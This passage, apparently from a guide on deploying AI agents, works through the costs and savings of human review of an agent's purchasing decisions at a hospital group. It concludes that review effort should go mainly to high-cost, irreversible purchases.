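At 4,000 items a day, the hospital group needs 42.3 hours of review, or about 53 hours of reviewers' time at 80% load. Suppose the agent also makes 20 mistakes a day that take an hour each to fix. The total is then 73 hours, or 1.1 minutes per item, so the agent saves time only if staff need longer than that to handle an item by hand. If they need five minutes, 4,000 items take 333 hours, and the agent saves about 260 hours a day. Reviewers are usually senior, and if their time costs twice as much as that of the staff who do the work by hand, the break-even point rises to about 1.9 minutes. However, some of the review is not new work, because staff already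 needed approval for exceptions before the group began using the agent.

The group can also check whether the review is worth its cost. If an hour of review costs £50, the 53 hours cost about £2,650 a day. If one in ten of the 180 cases is bad and reviewers catch 90% of those, they stop about 16 bad cases a day, at roughly £160 each. That is worth spending to stop the purchase of a £40,000 machine from an unsound supplier, but not to stop a £30 order of gloves. The group should therefore raise the threshold for small, reversible purchases and keep its reviewers' time for cases where a mistake would cost far more than £160.
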